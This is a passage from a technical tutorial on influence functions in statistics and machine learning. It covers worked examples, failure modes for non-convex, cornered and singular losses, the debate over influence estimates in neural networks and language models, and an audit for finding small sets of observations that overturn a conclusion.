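Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the original estimate but moves the refitted estimate by almost 2. An analyst who finds this pattern should report that the remaining data don't determine the coefficient.

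Firth's method, which corrects the zero-gradient equation to reduce bias, always gives finite estimates. In this example it amounts to adding half an observation of each kind, so the deletion moves the coefficient from ln(18.5/2.5) = 2.00 to ln(18.5/0.5) = 3.61. The influence estimate of the new coefficient is still too low, at 2.80. In general, Firth's correction depends on the features of every observation, so the influence calculation must also account for how the deletion changes the correction.

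### The choice of parameter

The exponential distribution is a common model for waiting times, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its mean is the sample average. For the data 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14, the mean is 4, and deleting the 14 lowers it to 1.5. We can describe the same distribution by its mean μ, its rate r = 1/μ or the logarithm of its mean. Both approximations change with this choice, although refitting gives the same distribution each time.

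With the mean μ as the parameter, each observation x has loss log μ + x/μ. The observation 14 has gradient −0.625, and the Hessian H is 0.3125, so the influence estimate for removing it is a shift of −2 in the mean, from 4 to 2. With the rate r as the parameter, the loss is −log r + rx, the gradient is 10 and H is 80. The estimated rate rises from 0.25 to 0.375, which corresponds to a mean of 2.67.

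| Parameter | Leverage of the 14 | Mean by influence | Mean by Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.2 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| Log of the mean | 0.7 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 2.00 | 14 |

On the mean scale, the Newton step moves the estimate from 4 to 14, but the correct estimate is 1.5. The second derivative of log μ + x/μ is 2x/μ³ − 1/μ², which is negative for observations below μ/2. At μ = 4 it is negative for each 1 and zero for each 2, so the loss curves downwards after the deletion. The Newton step therefore moves to the maximum of the quadratic approximation instead of a minimum. The problem can be detected before taking the step because the leverage is above 1, which is impossible with a convex loss.

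One remedy is to use a parameter in which the loss is convex, such as the rate. Repeated Newton steps on the rate give means of 2.46, 1.77, 1.54 and 1.50. Another remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, which never has negative eigenvalues. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) does this for influence estimates. For the mean of the four remaining points, the Fisher information is 4/16 = 0.25, so the estimated shift is −0.625/0.25 = −2.5, which equals the true shift. This exactness is special to simple models, but the protection against negative curvature is general. Lev and Wilson also tried both matrices in approximate cross-validation of a wide two-layer network with a very weak penalty. The Hessian-based estimates were unstable, while the Fisher-based ones followed the test loss.

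Since all the versions agree to first order, computing the estimate in two parameterizations is a quick test of whether the deletion is too large for a first-order estimate. It is too large if the two results imply noticeably different answers, as 2.67 and 2.00 do here.

### Losses with corners

A support vector machine is a classifier that replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s = yθᵀx. The hinge loss falls linearly until s reaches 1 and is zero from there on, so it has no curvature on either side. It has a corner at s = 1, where the derivative doesn't exist.

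Koh and Liang tested what this does to influence estimates. They trained such a classifier on the handwritten 1s and 7s, picked a misclassified test image, and refitted the model without each of the 100 most influential training images. With the derivatives at the corner set to zero, the formula considerably overestimated the changes in the test image's loss. They then kept the fitted parameters but replaced the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth function

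t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. With t = 0.001, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. With t = 0.1, it was 0.91.

A one-parameter example shows where the overestimate comes from. Let the loss be 2θ² plus five copies of max(0, 1 − θ). The minimum is at the corner, θ = 1. The penalty 2θ² has slope 4 there, and each of the five points can contribute any slope between −1 and 0, so together they can cancel it. Four points can still do so, but three cannot. Deleting points therefore gives:

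| Points deleted | Influence, using slope −1 | Smoothed influence, t = 0.01 | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.992 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.988 | 0.50 |

The unsmoothed estimate uses only the penalty's curvature, so it omits how strongly the points at the corner, s = 1, resist changes in the parameters. Smoothing turns the corner into a short stretch of very high curvature, which gives nearly the right answer for the first deletion. But it doesn't account for the second deletion pushing the remaining points off the corner and onto the slope. The path of the refitted parameters has a kink wherever a point reaches or leaves the corner, and a derivative computed before a kink doesn't apply after it.

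Penalties can have corners too. The L1 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, sets many parameters to exactly zero. Suppose ten measurements sum to 12, and we estimate their mean by least squares with the penalty 10|θ|. The estimate is (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2. If we delete a measurement of 3, the refit is exactly 0, but the influence estimate is −0.08. Lev and Wilson handle this with a proximal step, which approximates the likelihood by a parabola but keeps the penalty exact. In this example, the step gives 0, matching the refit. They also prove error bounds for the step, whereas the rates that Rubinstein and Hopkins derived for deletions don't cover such penalties.

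A constraint has a similar effect. A variance can't be negative, so in a model with several sources of variation the estimate for one of them may be exactly zero. The gradient there can be positive, since the loss would keep falling if the variance could go below zero. The derivation requires a zero gradient, so it doesn't apply in that case. One can hold the variance at zero and compute the shift for the other parameters. If the gradient for the variance is still positive at the shifted parameters, the constraint remains active. If it has turned negative, the variance will move away from zero and the model needs a refit.

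### Singular and nearly singular Hessians

If a dataset records income both in dollars and in thousands of dollars, the two columns are collinear, and many pairs of coefficients give the same predictions. H is singular, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist. We can't define how a change in the training data affects either coefficient, but we can still estimate how it affects a prediction. More generally, we can estimate the effect on a quantity φ if Hs = ∇φ has a solution, which it does when small movements along the unidentified directions leave φ unchanged. Every solution s then gives the same estimate, sᵀgₖ.

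Deletion can also create the problem. In the hospital model, only four children remained in the training data. Deleting them makes the child indicator zero for everyone, so the data contain no information about its coefficient. An L2 penalty then sets the refitted coefficient to zero, whatever its original value.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated a less obvious case in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, with 1,000 observations whose feature has a variance of only 0.001 and ten more about one unit away. The fitted slope is 7.40, and deleting the ten changes it to −1.04. The ten points supply roughly ten of the eleven units of curvature for the slope. The other 1,000 supply only one, so the refitted slope has a standard error of about 1. That puts it about one standard error from zero, so the remaining data don't establish a negative slope either.

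A single point can dominate the curvature even more. Huang and colleagues drew another 1,000 observations around the line y = −x and added one at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is almost exactly 1, and deleting the outlier changes it to about −1. The fitted line passes so close to the outlier that the outlier's residual is tiny. Without an intercept, the influence estimate for deleting it is about −0.000000002, while the true shift is −2. Huang and colleagues prove that as such a point moves further away, its influence estimate tends to zero, while the estimates for other points need not, so the outlier can rank below ordinary observations in estimated influence. In this example, the outlier's leverage is about 1 − 10⁻⁹, and dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage gives the true shift.

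Mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, have the added complication of a non-convex loss. In a model with two equally common groups of variance 1, centred at θ and −θ, each observation's loss is θ²/2 − log cosh(θx), apart from a constant. At θ = 0 its gradient is zero and its curvature is 1 − x². With ten observations, four at 1.1, four at −1.1 and two at 0, the total curvature at θ = 0 is 10 − 9.68 = 0.32, so the minimum is at θ = 0 and the fitted model has a single group.

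Deleting one of the zeros changes the curvature to 9 − 9.68 = −0.68, which makes θ = 0 a maximum of the negative log-likelihood, and the refit moves to 0.44 or −0.44. Both approximations predict no movement for this deletion or any other, because every observation has zero gradient at θ = 0. The Fisher information is also zero there, so switching to it doesn't help. The refits at 0.44 and −0.44 describe the same distribution with the groups' names exchanged, so in mixtures it is better to compare quantities that don't depend on the order of the groups.

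### What the finite-sample guarantees cover

Giordano and colleagues bound the error for the dataset at hand, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Their bound has three ingredients:

- δ is the largest change that the new weights make to the summed gradient or Hessian, divided by n, at any allowed parameter value.
- C is the largest size of the inverse of H/n over the same values.
- K is 1 plus a multiple of C, which grows with the number of parameters and with how fast the Hessian changes.

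If δ is small enough, the influence estimate is within 2C²Kδ² of the refit. For a fixed number of deletions, the error therefore shrinks like 1/n² if the gradients stay bounded. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* gives computable bounds for expansions with more terms.

In the logistic example, if we allow coefficients between −3 and 3, C is 22 and the theorem requires δ to be below about 0.007. Deleting one disagreeing point out of 20 gives δ = 0.048, so the theorem doesn't apply. With 200 observations in the same proportions, δ is 0.0048 and the error bound is 0.07. The actual error is 0.0013 and the shift is 0.051, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. If we allow coefficients up to 5, C rises to 150 and the theorem applies only with about 4,600 observations or more.

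The local condition from Rubinstein and Hopkins does much better here. With 20 observations and one deletion, the Newton step ends at 2.72, where the gradient is still 0.17. The curvature is at least 0.92 within 0.2 of that point, and 0.17/0.92 is less than 0.2, so the refit must lie within 0.19 of the Newton step. The actual distance is 0.17. After both deletions, the refit is infinite, and the condition correctly gives no bound because the curvature falls too quickly for any radius to satisfy it.

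Self-concordance replaces a fixed lower limit on the curvature with a limit on how fast the curvature changes. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) distinguishes two versions. In the original version, the third derivative is at most a constant times the second derivative to the power 3/2. The exponential distribution's loss has this property when the parameter is the rate. In the "pseudo" version, the third derivative is at most a constant R times the second. For logistic regression, R is the length of the longest feature vector. Moving the parameters by a distance Δ can then change the curvature by a factor of at most exp(RΔ). In the 20-point example, R is 1 and one deletion moves the coefficient by 0.69, so the curvature of each point's loss can at most halve or double, and it actually falls by 45%.

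Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, use the pseudo version to prove two results. The first bounds the squared difference between the influence computed from a sample and the influence in the whole population. The bound shrinks like 1/n, but grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the population's Hessian approaches zero. Simulated linear and logistic regressions with nine features matched the 1/n rate. This result concerns sampling noise, so it doesn't show how close the estimate is to a refit. The second result addresses refitting, but only for a new point added with a sufficiently small weight. Their measure of error stays the same under linear changes of parameter, such as a change of units, but not under nonlinear ones, such as replacing a mean with a rate.

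### A checking procedure

Before estimating any shift, check that the original fit has converged. A Newton step on the full data should be negligible. When Giordano and colleagues clustered gene-expression data, some optimizers stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the estimates were poor there. (Unfinished training is a bigger problem for neural networks.) Then, for each deletion that matters:

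1. Find the smallest share of curvature left in any direction. This is the smallest eigenvalue of H⁻¹(H − H_T). For the generalized linear models of the previous section, it equals 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the matrix K defined there, or 1 minus the leverage for a single point. Unlike the smallest eigenvalue of H − H_T itself, it doesn't depend on the features' units. A negative value rules out the Newton step, and a value near zero means that the remaining data barely determine some direction.
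2. Compare the influence and Newton-step estimates. A large gap means that the influence estimate is unreliable.
3. Take a second Newton step. If it isn't much smaller than the first, continue until the steps become negligible, or test for separation if they don't shrink.

The table applies these checks to the examples. Apart from the curvature, all the numbers are shifts in the parameter.

| Deletion | Curvature left | Influence | First Newton step | Second Newton step | Refit |
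|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, one point | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Logistic, both points | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.04 | infinite |
| Exponential, rate | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.417 |
| Exponential, mean | −0.20 | −2 | 10 | 15.9 | −2.5 |
| Distant outlier | 10⁻⁹ | −2 × 10⁻⁹ | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mixture, one zero | −2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ±0.44 |

No single check catches every failure. The separated data fail only the third check. The mixture passes that check, and only its negative curvature shows that the approximation fails.

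Finally, it helps to refit the model for a few deletions with the largest predicted shifts. The Newton-step or rescaled estimate is better for choosing these than plain influence, which would rank the distant outlier near the bottom. It also helps to include the points with the highest leverage, even if their predicted shifts are small. As Huang and colleagues point out, a refit that changes the conclusion shows that the conclusion depends on the deleted points, however poor the approximation used to choose them. Refits that leave the conclusion unchanged are weaker evidence that it is robust, because the approximation may have led to the wrong choice of points.

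## What the estimate means for neural networks

The derivation of the influence estimate assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian there is invertible. Neural networks rarely meet either condition, and a network retrained without one training point may end up with parameters far from the original ones. The estimate can still be computed, but researchers have disagreed since 2017 about what it predicts.

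### How a network breaks the derivation

The gradient is usually not zero when training stops. People stop early to save computation, or because further training would make the network fit noise. For example, suppose we estimate the mean of ten measurements that sum to 10, using gradient descent on the loss Σ½(yᵢ − θ)². Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.05, the first two steps reach 0.5 and 0.75. If we stop there, we are still short of the minimum at θ = 1.

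Now we delete a measurement of 3. Its gradient at 0.75 is −2.25 and H is 10, so the influence estimate is a shift of −0.225. Continuing to train on the other nine measurements until θ settles raises it to 0.778, a shift of +0.028. This shift has the opposite sign from the estimate because it includes the effect of the extra training. Continuing with all ten measurements would have raised θ to 1, so the deletion itself made a difference of −0.222, close to the estimate.

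Networks also have many optima, since they often have more parameters than observations. For example, suppose a linear model has two coefficients and is fitted to two observations, one with features (1, 0) and label 1, and the other with features (1, 1) and label 3. The coefficients (1, 2) fit both exactly. Without the first observation, any two coefficients that sum to 3 fit the second exactly. Training that continues from (1, 2) stays there, because the loss is already zero, but gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5). The prediction for features (1, 0) is therefore 1 after continued training and 1.5 after training from (0, 0). The influence estimate of the shift is zero, which matches only the result of continued training.

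After the deletion, the Hessian in this example has an eigenvalue of zero along the line of solutions. Large networks have many nearly flat directions before any deletion, and they have negative eigenvalues too. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found an eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier whose L2 penalty was of the order of 10⁻⁴, far too small to make the curvature positive. Estimates from conjugate gradients, which assume positive curvature, had no predictive power in their tests. They switched to conjugate residuals, a related solver that doesn't need this assumption.

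Finally, training starts from random parameters and visits the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Retraining once without a point therefore shows the combined effect of the deletion and this randomness.

### The fragility dispute

Koh and Liang reported an encouraging result in 2017 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. The network had not fully converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping. They then continued training without each of the most influential images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss had a correlation of 0.86.

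In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for other networks. They began with an iris flower classifier small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimates and refits was 0.97 with an L2 penalty and 0.51 without one. Widening the single hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

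They then studied larger image classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image and continued training with these images removed one at a time. The table gives the correlations for networks with an L2 penalty, from the smallest network to the deepest. "Hardest" is the test image with the highest loss, and "median" is one with a typical loss.

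| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The choice of test image and the choice of training images each mattered almost as much as the network. In the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low estimated influence than for those ranked highest. The penalty usually helped, but VGG13 on CIFAR-10 reached 0.79 without it.

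On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But the refits themselves were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes on all the data, without deleting any, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. The example with ten measurements had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, though this doesn't prove that there is none. They suggested that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions. However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters, so this wasn't an exact replication.

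The re-examination also found problems with how the estimates are checked. Rank correlation can be 0.85 whether the estimates match the true changes closely or differ greatly from them in size. In a network trained on MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during continued training, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum. But the larger networks in the re-examination, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, also showed low correlations. The re-examination therefore weakens the claim that depth and width cause the low correlations, but it doesn't show that the estimates reliably predict the results of refitting.

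### Splitting the gap into parts

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the calculation. They went from a refit to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

1. Start the refit from the trained parameters (a warm start) instead of the original random ones (a cold start). The change in the result is the warm-start gap.
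2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, as damping does. This gives the proximity gap.
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimize, to exclude the effect of extra training. This gives the non-convergence gap.
4. Replace the resulting optimization with its first-order approximation. This gives the linearization error.
5. Solve the linear equations approximately. This gives the solver error.

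Each of the five parts was measured by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data, averaged over 20 randomly chosen deletions. All five were negligible in penalized logistic regression, but in networks the gaps from the first three steps were much larger than the two errors. For a two-layer language model, the five distances were about 58, 31, 62, 5 and 3.

Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a stronger L2 penalty reduced the overall disagreement. More damping lowered the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error, as expected from the earlier results on groups. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they saw no strong relationship with depth.

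### The proximal Bregman response function

The result of the third step is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped and f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output for input xᵢ. For the deletion of observation z, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ℓ(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

(Bae and colleagues divide the sum by the number of observations N, so their damping constant is δ/N.)

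The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. For outputs u and original outputs uˢ, it uses the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ(u, uˢ) = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(uˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(uˢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ),

which measures how far the loss at u lies above the tangent drawn at uˢ. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs haven't changed. For squared error it equals ½(u − uˢ)², so the true label drops out. In effect, the network's own predictions replace the labels.

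The second term, −ℓ(z, θ), subtracts the loss on the deleted observation, so the parameters move in a direction that raises that loss. The third term keeps the parameters near θˢ and corresponds to damping.

Without the second term, θˢ is a minimum of this objective even if training stopped early. The zero-gradient condition therefore holds by construction, and implicit differentiation gives

shift ≈ (G + δI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θˢ),

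where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The rest of the Hessian vanishes because the divergence has zero slope with respect to the outputs at θˢ. So the damped Gauss-Newton estimate, which began as a practical substitute for the Hessian formula, is the exact first-order estimate of the PBRF. In the example with ten measurements and no damping, the PBRF is a shift of −0.25 and the influence estimate is −0.225. The difference is the leverage correction from an earlier section, a factor of 1/(1 − 0.1).

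Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three kinds of refit on MNIST. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures in the first two columns are lower than many of those from Basu and colleagues, probably in part because the deleted images were chosen at random and were not the most influential ones. Most single deletions have a tiny effect, which other sources of variation easily hide.

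High values in the last column show that the formula approximates the PBRF well, but the PBRF may not be the quantity an auditor wants. Some agreement is built in because the PBRF uses the same starting point and damping as the formula. The PBRF also ignores how the network reached θˢ. If a few examples taught the network a skill early in training and other data later reinforced it, removing those examples from the PBRF might change little, even though a network that never saw them might not have learned the skill in the same way.

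A simpler comparison, closer to an ordinary refit, is to continue training twice from θˢ, once with the point and once without, and take the difference. On two small regression datasets and two image datasets, this difference correlated with the influence estimates at 0.52 to 0.92. Continuing only without the point gave correlations of 0.05 to 0.44. Much of the apparent failure in these tests therefore came from omitting the run that keeps the point.

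### How long the prediction lasts

The control run doesn't help indefinitely, as Schioppa and colleagues showed by following the effect of a deletion from one training step to the next. Let rₜ be the first-order estimate of how far the deletion has moved the parameters after t steps. Each step of gradient descent updates it by

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)rₜ + ηₜgₖ(θₜ),

where ηₜ is the step size and Hₜ is the summed Hessian of the current batch. The last term appears only if the deleted point k is in that batch.

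For the ten measurements, r starts at 0. The gradient of the deleted measurement is −3 at θ = 0 and −2.5 at θ = 0.5, so r₁ = −0.15 and r₂ = 0.5 × (−0.15) − 0.125 = −0.20. Repeating the two steps without the measurement gives θ = 0.5425 instead of 0.75, an actual shift of −0.2075. TracIn, a popular method from 2020, adds up the gradient terms but omits the factor I − ηₜHₜ, which accounts for later steps partly undoing the effect of earlier ones. Here it would give −0.275.

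The same factor explains why predictions can fail. A small enough step shrinks the existing difference between the two runs where the curvature is positive, but any step enlarges it where the curvature is negative. With a curvature of −5 and a step size of 0.01, the difference grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. The runs soon differ too much for a first-order estimate to describe the distance between them.

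Schioppa and colleagues tested influence estimates by taking a partly trained network, slightly reducing the weight of one training point and continuing training with the batches in the same order as in a control run. They did this for 32 training points and recorded the loss on 16 test points, which gave 512 changes in loss to compare with the influence estimates at every step. For BERT, a language model that they had adapted to classify sentences, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped quickly to around zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was never as high, and it also declined. It also faded for T5 and a vision transformer.

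They concluded that an influence estimate predicts the effect of a short period of further training and should not be tested against a refit from scratch. They also used the estimates to correct misclassified test points. For each one, they found the 50 training points that most supported the wrong answer, relabelled them with the right one, and trained for up to 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected the error much more often than relabelling random points with the same original label. For the ResNet, the success rate rose by only 2%.

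### Differentiating through training

If the path matters, one can use unrolled differentiation, which computes the derivative along the whole path instead of at its end. The update for rₜ is one way to do this, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran it alongside training in 2025. The update needs one Hessian-vector product per step and no stored copies of earlier parameters, but it tracks only one deleted point or group at a time.

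The calculation can also run backwards. It starts with s = ∇φ, the gradient of the quantity of interest at the end of training, and goes back through the training steps. At each step, it adds ηₜgₖ(θₜ)ᵀs to the score of every point k in the batch, then replaces s with (I − ηₜHₜ)s. One backward pass gives scores for all training points, but it requires the parameters from every step, either stored or recomputed. Each new quantity of interest requires another pass.

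Sindlinger and colleagues say that two recent methods of this family, SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025), should match refits more closely than influence functions do. They did not evaluate either method because neither scales well to many queries. The approach suits someone who has one important question about one training run and can repeat that run exactly.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that if the step sizes shrink suitably and gradient descent converges to a local minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence formula plus a component along flat directions of the loss. The proof assumes that the deleted point's gradient has no component along the flat directions and that training converges quickly enough near the minimum, but it doesn't assume convexity. If training converges to a saddle point instead, they expect the unrolled derivative to diverge. In a small network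 that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions barely affected the predictions.

This is compatible with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed. They computed scores at an intermediate checkpoint and used them to predict where training would go next, whereas the theorem concerns the derivative at the end of a long run that has converged. Even there, the derivative describes only very small changes in a training example's weight, and deleting the example entirely can send training to a different minimum.

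### How the distribution of trained networks shifts

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that data attribution should account for the randomness of training. A dataset determines a probability distribution over networks, and each training run draws one sample from it. Their distributional training data attribution estimates how removing data changes this distribution.

One can train several networks with different seeds, compute the influence shift for each, and add it to that network's parameters. The shifted networks are approximate samples from the distribution of networks trained without the point. One can then compare the original and shifted networks by the mean or variance of a prediction, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

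The most influential point can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average prediction or by the change in how much predictions vary from run to run. In a regression with one input, removing one observation moved the average prediction furthest. Removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more, an effect that averages alone would not show.

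This view also explains many poor results for single deletions. Suppose a test loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, and deleting one point raises its mean by 0.001. Estimating that increase with a standard error half its size would take 80,000 runs with the point and 80,000 without it. If deleting a group raises the mean by 0.1, eight runs with the group and eight without it give the same relative precision. A low correlation with individual refits may therefore reflect noise in the refits rather than error in the estimate. For this reason, recent evaluations remove large random subsets and average over seeds, as Hong and colleagues did in the tests of Hessian approximations described earlier.

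### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

The sampling method from Kreer and colleagues, called Bayesian influence functions, also uses a distribution, but one around a single trained network. They draw parameters with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢℓ(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²),

so that parameters are more likely if they fit the data well and lie close to θˢ. As before, the covariance between φ(θ) and ℓ(zₖ, θ) over the draws estimates the effect of deleting observation k.

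If the loss is quadratic with its minimum at θˢ, the draws have covariance (H + γI)⁻¹. If the quantity and the point's loss are also nearly linear over the draws, the result is the damped influence estimate. The method differs from the influence formula when the loss isn't quadratic. For example, the function θ⁴ from an earlier section has zero curvature at its minimum, so the influence formula fails. But draws with probability density proportional to exp(−θ⁴) have a variance of about 0.34, so the covariance exists.

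To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues add random noise to ordinary gradient steps, which makes the parameters move randomly around θˢ. They tested the method by retraining a small ResNet, with about two million parameters, on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The method's predictions were about as accurate as those from EK-FAC, slightly better for small datasets and slightly worse for large ones, but EK-FAC was around five times faster.

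Results for language models are less settled. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters, the sampling estimates predicted the results of retraining less well than EK-FAC did. They attribute this to the difficulty of drawing good samples. In their speed test, sampling was about 100 times faster on a small set of queries for the largest models, which had up to billions of parameters. Refitting models of that size would have taken too much computation, so the test didn't measure accuracy. The results also depend on γ and other settings, and there is no established rule for choosing them.

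### Tests on language models

Few people can afford to refit a large language model to check a score, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead. This gives the scores a definite meaning, but someone who uses them to explain a model's behaviour still needs to know whether the top-ranked texts contributed to that behaviour.

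Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in 2026 with the pairs of models described earlier. Each pair has a full model and a filtered model, which was trained without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or stated a fact. They used four patterns and corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the queries the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so there was good reason to think the full model had learned the answer from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly among about five million others.

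Each grammatical query was a pair such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction removes influence on everything the two versions share. The table shows the best result for each kind of query, measured as the fraction of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern or fact.

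| Kind of query | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Simple keyword search found the relevant sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time and matched the best influence method on questions, but it did worse on the rest.

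Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", for example, "The boy hurt his knee" could also be useful evidence about which pronoun to use. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of this may be an artefact of scaling every gradient to the same length. That scaling favours very short texts, and 22% of the sentences were fragments without a finite verb.

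Facts were also harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, while removing sentences with words such as "anymore" lowered it from 86% to 54% in the largest grammar test. Sindlinger and colleagues summarize earlier work with a similar result. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

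The experiment tests whether the ten top-ranked sentences are relevant, not whether deleting them would change the answer. It used one seed per corpus size and models that are small by current standards. The results support using influence scores to find texts worth reading, especially for grammar, but not treating the top-ranked text as the source of an answer.

### Which check supports which claim

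Without any retraining, a network's influence score is a local estimate: it says roughly how the current network would respond if a point pulled on it a little less, while its other predictions stayed nearly fixed. Stronger claims need their own checks:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| A little more training with less weight on these points would change the prediction | Continue training with the old and new weights, using the same batch order, and compare the two runs after every few steps |
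| This particular run would have ended differently without these points | Repeat the run without them from the same seed and in the same batch order |
| Networks trained without these points tend to behave differently | Refit from scratch with and without them, using several seeds, and compare the averages |
| The network learned this behaviour from this kind of data | Remove all data of that kind, refit with several seeds and test the behaviour |

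For any of these checks, removing a group of top-ranked points is better than removing a single one, because the effect is easier to see. A random group of the same size should serve as a control. If removing the random group changes the prediction just as much, the top-ranked points are not especially influential. The number of seeds should depend on how much the prediction varies between runs on identical data, which can be estimated by fitting the model to the original dataset a few times.

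When even one refit takes too much compute, continued training is usually the only way left to check the estimate. It can support a decision to correct the current network by further training on selected examples, but it can't show what the network would have been like without those examples in its training data. It is therefore weak evidence for blaming a data supplier or for claiming that a deletion has removed everything the network learned from a text.

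## Finding a small set of observations that changes a conclusion

The earlier sections estimated the effect of deleting a given set of observations. But someone who doubts a published result rarely knows which observations to suspect, and there are far too many possible sets to refit the model without each one. Influence estimates simplify the search because the estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its points, so the set of a given size with the largest estimated effect consists of the points with the highest scores.

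### The audit step by step

Broderick and colleagues turned this idea into a general check on statistical results. Let φ be the quantity of interest, and suppose an analyst may drop at most a share α of the observations. They define three things:

- the maximum influence perturbation, which is the largest rise in φ that such a deletion can cause
- the most influential set, which is the set that causes it
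- the perturbation-inducing proportion, which is the smallest α that raises φ by more than a chosen amount Δ

The choice of φ and Δ depends on the conclusion being tested. For a positive, statistically significant coefficient θ with standard error s, an analyst might ask whether deleting observations can push θ below zero, push θ − 1.96s below zero so that the result loses significance, or push θ + 1.96s below zero so that the result becomes significant with the opposite sign. In each case, φ is the negative of the quantity to be pushed below zero, and Δ is that quantity's current value.

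The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model once and compute each observation's score, ∇φᵀH⁻¹gₖ, with the extra term from earlier if φ also depends on the weights directly.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Add them up from the top, stopping at αn observations or at the first negative score. To estimate the perturbation-inducing proportion, stop when the total exceeds Δ.
4. Refit the model once without the chosen observations.

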